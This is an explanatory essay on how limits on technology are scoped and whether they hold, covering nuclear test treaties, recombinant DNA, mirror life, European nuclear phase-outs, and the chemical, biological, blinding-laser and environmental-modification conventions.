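# Restraining a Whole Field, One Application or a Measured Quantity: Which Limits on Technology Hold

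## Three levels of restraint and what it means for one to hold

Technological restraint means holding back from a technology that people could develop or use. States have practised it through treaties, export rules and domestic law, and sometimes by quietly dropping a programme. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), defines restraint as a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. Maas's cases include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and an early Soviet internet. The limits that states negotiate with each other are often narrower, forbidding some part of a technology while leaving the rest in use. Whether such a limit holds depends largely on which part it forbids.

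How much technology to forbid became a public argument in 2000. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had called for "relinquishment" of research on self-replicating technologies in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, shared Joy's fears but rejected the remedy. He argued that abandoning broad areas would push the work underground and leave it to less responsible people, and that nanotechnology in particular was not a single project that anyone could call off. The two disagreed about the "granularity of relinquishment", or how broad the limits should be. Kurzweil's scale runs from giving up all technology, through giving up whole fields, down to "fine-grained" limits such as a guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment.

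Proposals to restrain artificial intelligence have reopened the argument about what a limit on technology should cover. Some people want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Others want to forbid particular uses of AI, or regulate models above a measured level of ability or a stated amount of computation.

### The three levels

Whole-field restraint limits all work in a field of technology, whatever its purpose or scale. Application restraint limits one use of a technology while its other uses stay permitted. A numerical limit, or threshold, applies only above, below or between stated values of a measured quantity, such as weight, range or explosive force.

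Treaties on nuclear explosions include a total ban and limits by environment, purpose and size. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), forbids all nuclear explosions, anywhere and for any purpose. The *Partial Test Ban Treaty* (1963) forbids explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and forbids them underground only if radioactive debris leaves the territory of the state responsible. The *PNE Treaty* (1976), between the United States and the Soviet Union, governs peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those for large engineering works. The same two countries' *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) forbids underground weapon tests with a yield (the energy released) above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT.

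| Rule | Purpose | Place | Size it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive ban (1996) | Any | Anywhere | Any |
| Partial ban (1963) | Any | Atmosphere, space, under water; underground if debris crosses a border | Any |
| Peaceful explosions (1976) | Peaceful only | Underground, outside weapon test sites | Single explosions above 150 kilotons |
| Yield ceiling (1974) | Weapon tests only | Underground | Above 150 kilotons |

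The levels nest, and a rule can be as broad as possible in one column of the table and narrow in the next, as the partial ban is with purpose and place. Calling a limit "whole-field" means little unless the field is named. Even the comprehensive ban is broad only if the field is nuclear explosions, and it is rather narrow measured against nuclear technology as a whole. FAS's *Article I*, an American commentary on the treaty's first article published on the Federation of American Scientists website, lists what the ban still allows: power reactors, computer modelling of weapons, laser fusion, and "subcritical" experiments, which use fissile material without setting off a nuclear explosion.

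The treaty on peaceful explosions does the reverse, setting numerical limits within a rule about purpose. A single explosion may not exceed 150 kilotons. A group of explosions, fired no more than five seconds apart, may total up to 1,500 kilotons if the other side can identify each one and determine its yield. Above certain sizes, the other side's observers have the right to attend. A White House text of 1976, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, explains that the limits are needed because there is no essential distinction between the technology of a nuclear device for peaceful work and that of a weapon. Without a ceiling to match the one on weapon tests, either country could have tested a large warhead and claimed that it was digging a canal.

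A rule's breadth is separate from the stage at which it applies, whether development, possession or use. For example, a rule can forbid every use of a weapon without restricting any research on it.

### The parts of a limit

Any limit has five parts: the harm its makers fear, the thing they name or measure, the boundary, the exceptions, and the means of checking. The 1963 treaty states most of them. Its preamble gives two harms, radioactive contamination of the environment and the arms race. The thing named is a nuclear explosion. The boundary consists of the three environments and, for underground explosions, the national border that debris must not cross. One exception is not in the text. According to the FAS commentary, the negotiators clearly understood that the ban did not cover the use of nuclear weapons in war. The treaty also has no article on checking compliance.

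Limits stated in words need as much care as limits stated in numbers, and even a total ban requires agreement on what it covers. The comprehensive test ban in effect sets a ceiling of zero, but its text does not define "nuclear explosion". American negotiators decided at the outset that a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead share an understanding that a test counts as a nuclear explosion if it produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction.

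A limit may also leave something out because it is hard to check. During the negotiations on the comprehensive test ban, one proposal would have forbidden preparing for a test as well as carrying one out. According to the FAS commentary, it failed because delegations thought it unnecessary, too hard to define, and too complicated and costly to verify. The United States also wanted to keep its ability to resume testing if it ever withdrew.

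### Proxies and verification

A proxy is a quantity that a rule measures in place of the harm it is meant to prevent. Some rules hardly need one. The trigger in the 1963 treaty is debris drifting over a border, which is itself part of the contamination deplored in the preamble. The 1974 treaty limits the yield of underground tests as a proxy for the development of more powerful warheads. An underground explosion of 160 kilotons does not hurt anyone by being larger than one of 140. The Arms Control Association describes the treaty's effect as preventing tests of weapons beyond the "fractional-megaton range".

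Rule-makers accept proxies such as weight, distance and ground motion largely because they can measure them, which they can't do with intentions or future dangers. But the rule then depends on a link between the measured quantity and the harm, and nothing in the rule itself maintains that link.

Verification is how parties check that others are keeping a limit. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives it three functions: detecting violations, deterring them, and letting a party that complies demonstrate it. A government under false suspicion needs inspectors as much as its accusers do. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on the central trade-off: the openness that assures a rival of compliance may also show the rival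 where to strike. Some limits have worked without inspections. For some of their Cold War treaties, the superpowers relied on their own intelligence.

Verification often needs proxies too, and a recent dispute shows how much its results can depend on them. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. China called the charge groundless. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic research institute, reviewed the records, which the NPT Briefing Book summarizes, and found one small event, of magnitude roughly 2.5 to 3.0, that might have come from the area of China's Lop Nur test site. Magnitude is a proxy for yield, and converting one into the other requires an assumption about whether the testers weakened the seismic signal, which is called "decoupling". If the event was an explosion without decoupling, its yield was about 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT. With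 decoupling, the yield could have been several hundred tonnes and, in ideal conditions, more than a thousand. The event could also have been a small earthquake, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American charge.

The comprehensive ban sets the limit at zero, but the treaty's monitoring network can reliably detect only explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, according to Robert Floyd, the head of the organisation that runs it. The treaty provides for on-site inspections to deal with smaller events, but these can begin only once it enters into force, which requires ratification by nine more states.

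### Four tests of holding

People may mean different things when they say a limit "held", and a limit can do well by one meaning and badly by another. Four tests distinguish these meanings.

A limit can hold in the sense that the parties comply with it. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) defines compliance as conformity between behaviour and a rule, and warns against inferring much from it. The international whaling treaties are the standard example. For most of their history, the total quotas roughly matched what the whaling industry wanted to catch anyway, so compliance was nearly perfect and behaviour hardly changed. *On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) notes that the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Even the compliance record may be partly false, because evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had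 falsified its catch data. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs and colleagues, 1996) argues more generally that high compliance is often a product of how states write their treaties, since governments choose the rules they will have to obey and can choose easy ones.

Another test is whether the limit lasts. Legal status is a poor guide to this. The Arms Control Association reports that the comprehensive test ban has 188 signatures and that no state openly violates it thirty years after its conclusion, although it has never entered into force. But the ban is under strain. Russia's parliament voted in 2023 to withdraw ratification, and in October 2025 President Donald Trump announced an order to start testing American weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lasting thirty years does not show that a limit will continue to hold.

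A limit can also fail because it no longer bounds the harm, even if everyone complies. Suppose that ten countries fear drones that could destroy a bridge, which takes a 20-kilogram charge. Current drones can lift a third of their own weight, so the ten agree that nobody will build a drone heavier than 50 kilograms, which could carry only about 17. Inspectors visit the factories every year with a scale. Over the next decade, better motors and batteries raise the lift to half of a drone's weight, and a 50-kilogram drone can now carry 25. No country has cheated and the agreement is still in force, but any of the ten can now destroy a bridge with a drone that passes inspection. Weight was a decent proxy for the harm when the countries signed, but it stopped being one as the technology improved. A limit on payload would have stayed closer to the harm, but inspectors could not check it by weighing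 the drone.

A limit can also have an effect even when it is often broken. Raustiala points to Los Angeles, which regularly broke the federal limit on ozone pollution throughout the 1990s. In the late 1980s the city could exceed that limit on 180 days in a year; the estimate for 1999 was under sixty. Other causes may have contributed, but few people would conclude from the city's poor compliance that the law had done nothing.

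Raustiala's own measure is effectiveness, meaning whether the rule produced a desired change in behaviour that would not have happened otherwise. This question underlies all four tests. When the economies of the former Soviet states collapsed, pollution fell with output, and those states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties that had not changed anyone's behaviour. Telling such cases from real restraint usually means guessing what people would have done without the rule, although some of these guesses are good.

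The remaining test is whether the limit merely moves the activity elsewhere. This is substitution, the shift of effort from what a rule limits to something it permits that serves the same end. The 1963 treaty permitted underground testing, and the United States and the Soviet Union moved their programmes underground. This greatly reduced fallout but did much less to curb the arms race, the other harm named in the preamble, because weapon designers could keep testing.

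## Restraint on a whole field of technology

A ban on a field of technology has to define what it covers, and lawmakers usually define it by either a technique or a product. A ban on a technique, such as joining DNA from different species, applies to everyone who uses it, including people whose work is harmless. If the ban is on a product, such as a power station or a new kind of living cell, people can still do all the work that leads up to making it.

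It also matters who decides where a restricted field begins and ends. The people who understand a field best usually work in it and would lose that work under a ban. Molecular biologists decided the question for recombinant DNA in the 1970s, while voters and parliaments decided it for nuclear power. Scientists are still arguing about it for mirror life, and nobody yet has the authority to settle it.

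The main argument for broad limits is that when a rule permits a little of something, people work up to the permitted amount and then argue that the next step is a small one. A total ban gives them no permitted amount to start from. It should also be easier to check, because any amount of the forbidden activity is a violation and inspectors don't need to measure it.

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, often so that a bacterium will copy a foreign gene as it grows. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.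 For other animal DNA the committee asked only for caution. The request was narrower than the halt to genetic engineering that people often remember.

The halt had no legal force. It lasted until February 1975, when researchers met at Asilomar, in California, to decide whether to end it. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) records their conclusion that most of the work should go ahead, with containment matched to the estimated risk of each experiment.

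They first described four levels of containment. The lowest required lab coats and no eating at the bench. The second added safety cabinets and a ban on sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth. The third added gloves and negative air pressure. The highest required air locks, showers on the way out and treatment of the exhaust air.

Within seven months of the request to stop, they had sorted experiments into these levels, largely by where the DNA came from. Experiments with bacteria that already swap genes in nature went into the lowest level. Those with DNA from birds and mammals went into the third, because that DNA was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. A few kinds of experiment remained off limits: work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, work with toxin genes, and cultures of more than 10 litres if the organisms could make something harmful.

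The change depended on a technical idea and a political one. Researchers realised at the meeting that they could breed bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would matter much less. They also agreed to start with strict rules and loosen them as knowledge improved.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned the scheme into guidelines. These set four grades of physical and three of biological containment, and prohibited six classes of experiment. They bound researchers who took NIH money, while private companies followed them voluntarily. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several more times by 1982, when most experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice. That year American regulators approved human insulin made by recombinant bacteria.

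Compliance was good but not perfect. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the clones. The halt lasted only months, but the guidelines that replaced it are still in force in a much weaker form. The limit led to little harmful substitution, and some of the effort went into making safer bacteria.

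It is harder to say whether the restriction limited the harm. No recombinant organism caused an epidemic while the rules were strict, but none did after they were loosened either, so most of the experiments were most likely never very dangerous. The halt gave researchers time to find that out, but it is weaker evidence that a field can stay closed once people have found uses for it.

### Mirror life

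Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might do so in ten to thirty years.

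In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create mirror bacteria. They start from the fact that immune systems recognise microbes largely by molecular shape. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that alert parts of the immune system, and do not reliably trigger antibodies. The body clears the ordinary bacteria that constantly enter through small breaks in the skin and gut, but mirror bacteria that entered the same way might multiply.

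Outside the body, the viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, which could live on nutrients that have no handedness, as the common gut bacterium *E. coli* can. The group could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of its members had been sceptical at first, and some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

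The group considered the Asilomar remedy, containment, and rejected it. Scientists could engineer a mirror bacterium to need a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but evolution or human error might undo that. Even if the safeguard worked, someone else could remove it fairly easily once the organism existed. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could spread them through every ecosystem. If this is right, no level of containment is high enough. Chemists can also make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. The group therefore recommended that nobody be permitted to do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria.

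BBC Science Focus's *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026) reports some disagreement about the danger. The biochemist David Perrin points to animal studies in which short mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses, and notes that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness. The point about antibiotics does little to answer the ecological worry, since no one could treat a whole ecosystem with them. The immune evidence bears directly on the central claim, and researchers can test it further with mirror molecules alone.

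Most of the argument since then has been about which earlier steps to stop. Adamala and colleagues also want to prevent anyone from making a full mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell, and would consider monitoring purchases of the chemical units of mirror DNA. They want no new restrictions on research into mirror drugs, and think most work on building ordinary cells from scratch should continue.

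The hardest case is the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that reads genetic instructions and assembles proteins, and a working mirror version could produce mirror proteins far faster than chemists can. At a September 2025 workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the biochemist Andrew Ellington suggested it might be a red line. A mirror ribosome could become part of a self-copying mixture of purified components, and someone could then enclose it in a membrane. Other participants thought large technical hurdles might remain between a mirror ribosome and a living cell.

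Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016, argues against stopping the research. Zhu (2025) notes that the group took nearly four years to make a single mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and that a cell needs hundreds or thousands of different components. Dozens of mirror molecules are already under development as drugs. Zhu also warns that if a danger this distant justifies a moratorium on basic research, the same reasoning would justify restrictions across much of biology, chemistry, physics and computer science.

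Zhu proposes a checkpoint instead. Governments would wait until someone assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from natural parts, and then write rules against harmful mirror organisms, since a mirror version would still take much longer to make. The weakness of this plan is that the delay could shrink. A mirror cell requires a method for assembling a cell and a supply of mirror parts. Reaching the checkpoint would be a large step towards the method, and research on the parts would have continued freely in the meantime. The further that research had progressed, the less time governments would have to write the rules.

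Sebastian Oehm, who co-authored the 2024 warning and co-founded a company working on mirror proteins, argues the opposite in BBC Science Focus. He says the line should be some distance before the disaster, because a line just short of it leaves the world at risk if anyone crosses it even slightly. His argument about where to put the line is persuasive, but following it gives up some of the simplicity that made a broad ban attractive, because the line no longer matches what people fear and experts have to agree on which earlier steps are too close.

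Even the product at the centre of the ban is hard to define. Participants at the National Academies workshop took mirror life to mean a self-replicating organism made "entirely" from molecules of the opposite handedness. But Adamala and colleagues describe a possible route in which scientists convert an ordinary bacterium step by step. A ban that used the workshop's wording would not cover the partly mirror organism until the last step. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, finds a similar problem with synthetic cells. They range from lifeless mixtures of chemicals to things with genomes, but much existing oversight is based on identifying particular organisms or DNA sequences.

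Official bodies have mostly sided with the warning. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes mirror life as a possible catastrophe, though it sees no great concern in mirror molecules. The UN Scientific Advisory Board wrote in March 2026 that international guardrails should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is working out where those guardrails should go. These verdicts are not wholly independent, because the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, whose advisers include eleven signatories of the 2024 warning, requested the National Academies workshop and provides the working group's secretariat.

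The restraint on mirror life has hardly been tested. BBC Science Focus reports that no group is known to be trying to create a mirror organism, although the EU, the United States and China all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. This is weak evidence of compliance, because nobody could make a mirror organism today anyway. Better evidence of restraint is that scientists who wanted to make one have given up the goal. A switch to chemical synthesis would be welcome, because it serves most of the same purposes without the organism. Whether the restraint lasts, and whether it limits the harm, will depend on what people do once they can make a mirror cell.

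### Nuclear power in four countries

Nuclear power differs from mirror life because the plants already existed, or were ready to run, when four European countries decided to reject it. Their laws covered less than the phrase "nuclear phase-out" suggests.

| Country | What the law did | What stayed legal | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Forbade power plants that use fission (1978; constitutional law since 1999) | Research reactors, imported electricity | Ban in force |
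| Italy | Removed legal support for plants (1987); cancelled a plan for new ones (2011) | Research reactors, imported electricity | No power reactors; the government proposed a return in October 2025 |
| Germany | Forbade new commercial plants (2002); set closing dates for the rest (2011) | Research reactors, uranium enrichment, fuel manufacture | Ban in force; last plants closed in April 2023 |
| Belgium | Forbade new commercial plants and closed old ones at 40 years (2003) | Research reactors, imported electricity | Parliament repealed the ban in May 2025; two reactors still run |

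Austria had finished building a nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, when voters rejected it in November 1978 by about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. The plant never started. Austria's ban on nuclear power has lasted nearly half a century, probably partly because the country had no working reactors to shut down.

In 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, Italian voters repealed three provisions: the government's power to site a nuclear plant over local objections, payments to towns that hosted one, and the right of the state utility, Enel, to join nuclear projects abroad. The vote did not ban nuclear power, but politicians took it as a rejection of the technology, and the last reactors closed in 1990. A later government passed a law to build new ones, but about 94% of those voting rejected it in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident.

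The pressure for exceptions was much stronger in Germany and Belgium, which had working reactors to close. Germany's 2002 law limited how much more electricity each reactor could produce. In 2010 a new government extended the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years, but in 2011, after Fukushima, it reversed itself and set 2022 as the deadline for closing them. An energy crisis then delayed the last closures to April 2023.

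Belgium postponed reactor closures several times before its parliament voted to end the nuclear phase-out. The country still shut five of its seven reactors between 2022 and 2025, the last about six months after the vote.

All four countries complied with their own laws, but compliance is weak evidence of restraint when a parliament can move a deadline before it arrives. Austria's ban held up best over time and Belgium's worst. Each law removed the risk of an accident at home once the plants had closed or, in Austria's case, never opened, but none could do much about accidents elsewhere. Fallout from Chernobyl reached Austria in 1986, eight years after it voted against nuclear power.

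Austria and Italy made considerable use of substitutes for domestic nuclear power. Austria built a coal-fired plant at Dürnrohr, close to its idle reactor. Italy imports electricity from France, which generates most of its power from nuclear plants, and the Italian utility Enel bought control of Slovakia's nuclear operator in 2006.

### When a broad limit is worth its cost

A broad limit requires the least sacrifice when it covers little that people want. Maas's Verfassungsblog survey of past restraint identifies several features that seem to have helped countries hold back on their own, including a long development time, an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way. Mirror bacteria fit this description fairly well, but mirror drugs do not, which is why almost everyone wants to exempt them from the ban. Recombinant DNA and nuclear power do not fit it either. Researchers found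 recombinant DNA useful from the start, and nuclear power was already supplying homes and factories in Germany and Belgium.

A ban can also discourage work it doesn't cover if people are unsure where it ends. Maas notes that mechanised sawmills went unused in England for centuries, partly because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A scientist or funder who is unsure whether a mirror enzyme counts as "mirror life" may likewise avoid harmless work. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that the science-policy adviser Gérard Escher, speaking on a panel, argued for clear, narrow red lines over sweeping frameworks meant to anticipate every danger.

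A limit on a whole field is easier to check for some technologies than for others. Nobody can run a commercial nuclear power station in secret, but a mirror bacterium would fit in a flask. Inspectors would have to look for its ingredients instead, and those have legitimate uses. One idea reported by BBC Science Focus is to let companies sell mirror DNA that contains a few genes, but not a whole genome or a significant part of one. This would require deciding how many genes to allow.

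## Restraint on one application of a technology

A rule that forbids a purpose instead of a material leaves laboratories and factories free to work and bans only one use of the results. Lawmakers also do not have to decide how many genes are too many. The treaties against biological and chemical weapons both take this approach, largely because banning the materials was never practical. Vaccine makers grow dangerous microbes, and waterworks purify drinking water with chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War.

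### The general purpose criterion

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). Article I forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep microbes and toxins if the kind or the amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". ("Prophylactic" means preventing disease, as a vaccine does.) The article doesn't list specific germs, so a flask of anthrax bacteria can be legal or illegal depending on why a state holds it. The wording also favours the accuser, at least on paper, because a state that holds such material needs a peaceful reason for it.

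The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, puts intention first. Article II, published by the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the treaty), counts every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities must also be consistent with those purposes. The permitted purposes are:

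- industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity
- law enforcement, including riot control

Lawyers call this kind of clause a general purpose criterion. Because it refers to purpose, it covers every poison, including undiscovered ones. Because it also refers to types and quantities, outsiders can check whether a supply fits its stated use. For example, a clinic that injects tiny doses of botulinum toxin to relax muscles can easily explain a small supply but not a kilogram.

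The criterion can make the same chemical legal for the police and illegal for an army. Police may use CS, a common tear gas, on rioters, but the treaty forbids using it as a method of warfare. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report from a Washington think tank, calls this result perverse. The rule is at least easy to apply when the setting is clear. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that samples from the battlefield in Ukraine contained CS in several instances.

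The words "law enforcement" have caused more trouble. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where armed militants were holding hundreds of people, and more than a hundred hostages died, most of them from the gas. Russia regarded this as law enforcement. In 2021 the treaty's members decided by vote that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. This reinterpretation made the ban stricter without changing the treaty's text, but another majority could read an exception more broadly.

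### Lists and the Novichok agents

The chemical treaty also has lists, called schedules, of chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1 is for those with few or no uses except as weapons. The lists exist for verification, and the ban also covers unlisted chemicals, such as chlorine, when they are used as weapons. In January 2026, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had attacked the town of Kafr Zeita with a chlorine cylinder in 2016, injuring 35 people.

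The Novichoks, several families of nerve agent that Soviet chemists developed from the 1970s, show why a list is a poor substitute for the ban itself. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not try to add them to the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that these governments feared exposing intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new class of poison. The schedules stayed the same for more than twenty years.

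In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury, where he lived. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died that summer after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied any part in the attack.

Two proposals to update Schedule 1 followed. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands wanted to list two families of Novichok, leaving four parts of the molecule free to vary. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) estimates that this would cover roughly 300 billion possible chemicals, without counting some of the permitted variations. Russia's version of the same two families covered seven chemicals. The broad version was harder to evade, but critics pointed out that it might include chemicals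 of fairly low toxicity. Russia also proposed listing other chemicals, including a Novichok that the broad version did not cover.

Members adopted both proposals in November 2019, after Russia dropped one disputed group of chemicals. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). On 20 August, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia. He had been poisoned with another Novichok, which was not on the new list, although Kelle notes that it shared structural elements with two of the new entries.

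Using it was still illegal, as using the Salisbury agent had been before 2020. Listing a chemical adds duties to declare it and accept inspections, but these duties have gaps. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that a laboratory making less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine does not have to declare them. Nor does a member have to declare a Novichok facility it has already dismantled. In April 2018, a month after Britain accused it of the Salisbury attack, Russia announced that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks were developed.

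Navalny recovered, returned to Russia and died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. Two years later, five governments accused Russia of poisoning him with epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) says that samples from Navalny confirmed the toxin's presence. Russia rejected the charge. It also argued, as Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’* reports, that the chemical treaty does not cover epibatidine.

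This would be a good argument if the treaty banned only the chemicals on its schedules, but it covers others too. Epibatidine is not on the schedules, and chemists have made it since the 1990s. They hoped it would lead to new painkillers but gave up because the risk of overdose was too high. The OPCW director-general replied that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from a frog or a laboratory. Article II plainly supports this. Its general purpose criterion covers new poisons as well as known ones, which is its great advantage over a list.

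### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The same kind of wording did not prevent the largest known breach of an arms control treaty. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of three governments that kept the treaty's official copies. Around the time it signed, it began to enlarge its germ weapons programme. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s whose official business was vaccines and other civilian products. Biopreparat and military laboratories developed anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases as weapons. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

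Soviet officials hid the work because they knew it was illegal, so unclear drafting was not to blame. The treaty made hiding it fairly easy, since vaccine factories and germ weapon factories can use the same fermenters, safety equipment and trained staff. Soviet planners also relied heavily on plants that would begin mass production only if war seemed close, so there was less for a test of quantity to detect in peacetime.

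The treaty gave other countries no right to inspect. A member with a complaint can ask for consultations, which are voluntary, or go to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) explains that this weakness remains. Epibatidine is both a toxin and a chemical, so the biological and chemical weapons treaties both cover it, but the five governments took their case to the OPCW because the biological treaty has no body to investigate it. A working group is discussing compliance and verification measures before a review conference in 2027.

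In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but even this accident did not settle whether the Soviet Union was making biological weapons. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant, but some respected scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the meat story plausible. After the Soviet collapse, Meselson led a team that went to Sverdlovsk and mapped where the victims had been. In 1994 the team reported in *Science* that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, and that animals had died further along the same line.

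By then insiders had revealed much of the rest. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it existed and ordered it shut down. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits ended within a few years, and foreign inspectors never entered Russia's military biological laboratories.

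The lack of inspections may also have encouraged the breach, because the United States had no good way to prove that it was keeping its word. It had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and closed its programme, but former participants in the Soviet programme have recalled that their superiors did not believe it had done so.

Inspections would have helped, but they do not settle everything. Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013 and came under unusually close scrutiny. In March 2026 the OPCW still listed 19 of 26 issues with Syria's declaration as unresolved, along with more than 100 locations that may have been involved in its programme. However, the inspectors had found the discrepancies and could keep asking about them.

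### Blinding lasers and changes to the environment

Some bans name a much narrower purpose than poisoning or spreading disease. A 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons forbids the use of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. This applies even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions. Members also may not transfer such weapons to anyone. The protocol defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of sight, and sets a number for "seriously disabling": vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes. (A person with 20/200 vision must stand 20 feet from something that most people can make out from 200.)

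Armies gave up very little. They may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and damage enemy sensors, and the protocol does not prohibit blinding that happens as a side effect of such legitimate uses. They may also use "dazzlers", which blind people only temporarily. CNAS credits the ban's success partly to this narrowness, since a dazzler can put an enemy out of action with much less suffering. This substitution is welcome because dazzlers do less of the harm that the rule exists to prevent.

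The ban has held well for three decades, and no war since has left large numbers of soldiers blinded by lasers. It probably made some difference, since a Chinese company was advertising a laser that could damage eyes in 1995, and the United States cancelled a portable laser weapon around the time that negotiators finished the protocol. But a laser that only blinds people was never as useful as a rifle, so countries have given up little by keeping the rule. The distinction between dazzling and blinding lasers is also less clear than it looks. A beam that dazzles at a distance may do permanent damage close up, and whether the protocol bans a weapon depends on what its makers designed it to do.

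The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) of 1977 came out of a military campaign. Between 1967 and 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to lengthen the rainy season and muddy North Vietnamese supply routes. ENMOD forbids hostile uses of techniques that deliberately manipulate natural processes, if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Peaceful uses remain legal, and several countries seed clouds today to bring rain.

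The treaty itself does not define the three words. The negotiators recorded their meanings in a separate understanding, which applies to this treaty only:

| Word | Agreed meaning |
|---|---|
| Widespread | Covering an area of several hundred square kilometres |
| Long-lasting | Lasting for months, or about a season |
| Severe | Involving serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, natural and economic resources or other assets |

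Because ENMOD joins the words with "or", any one of them is enough. Another 1977 treaty, an addition to the Geneva Conventions, forbids methods of war that cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to nature. The damage must be all three, and many governments took "long-term" to mean decades. Damage could therefore meet ENMOD's test but fall far short of the other treaty's.

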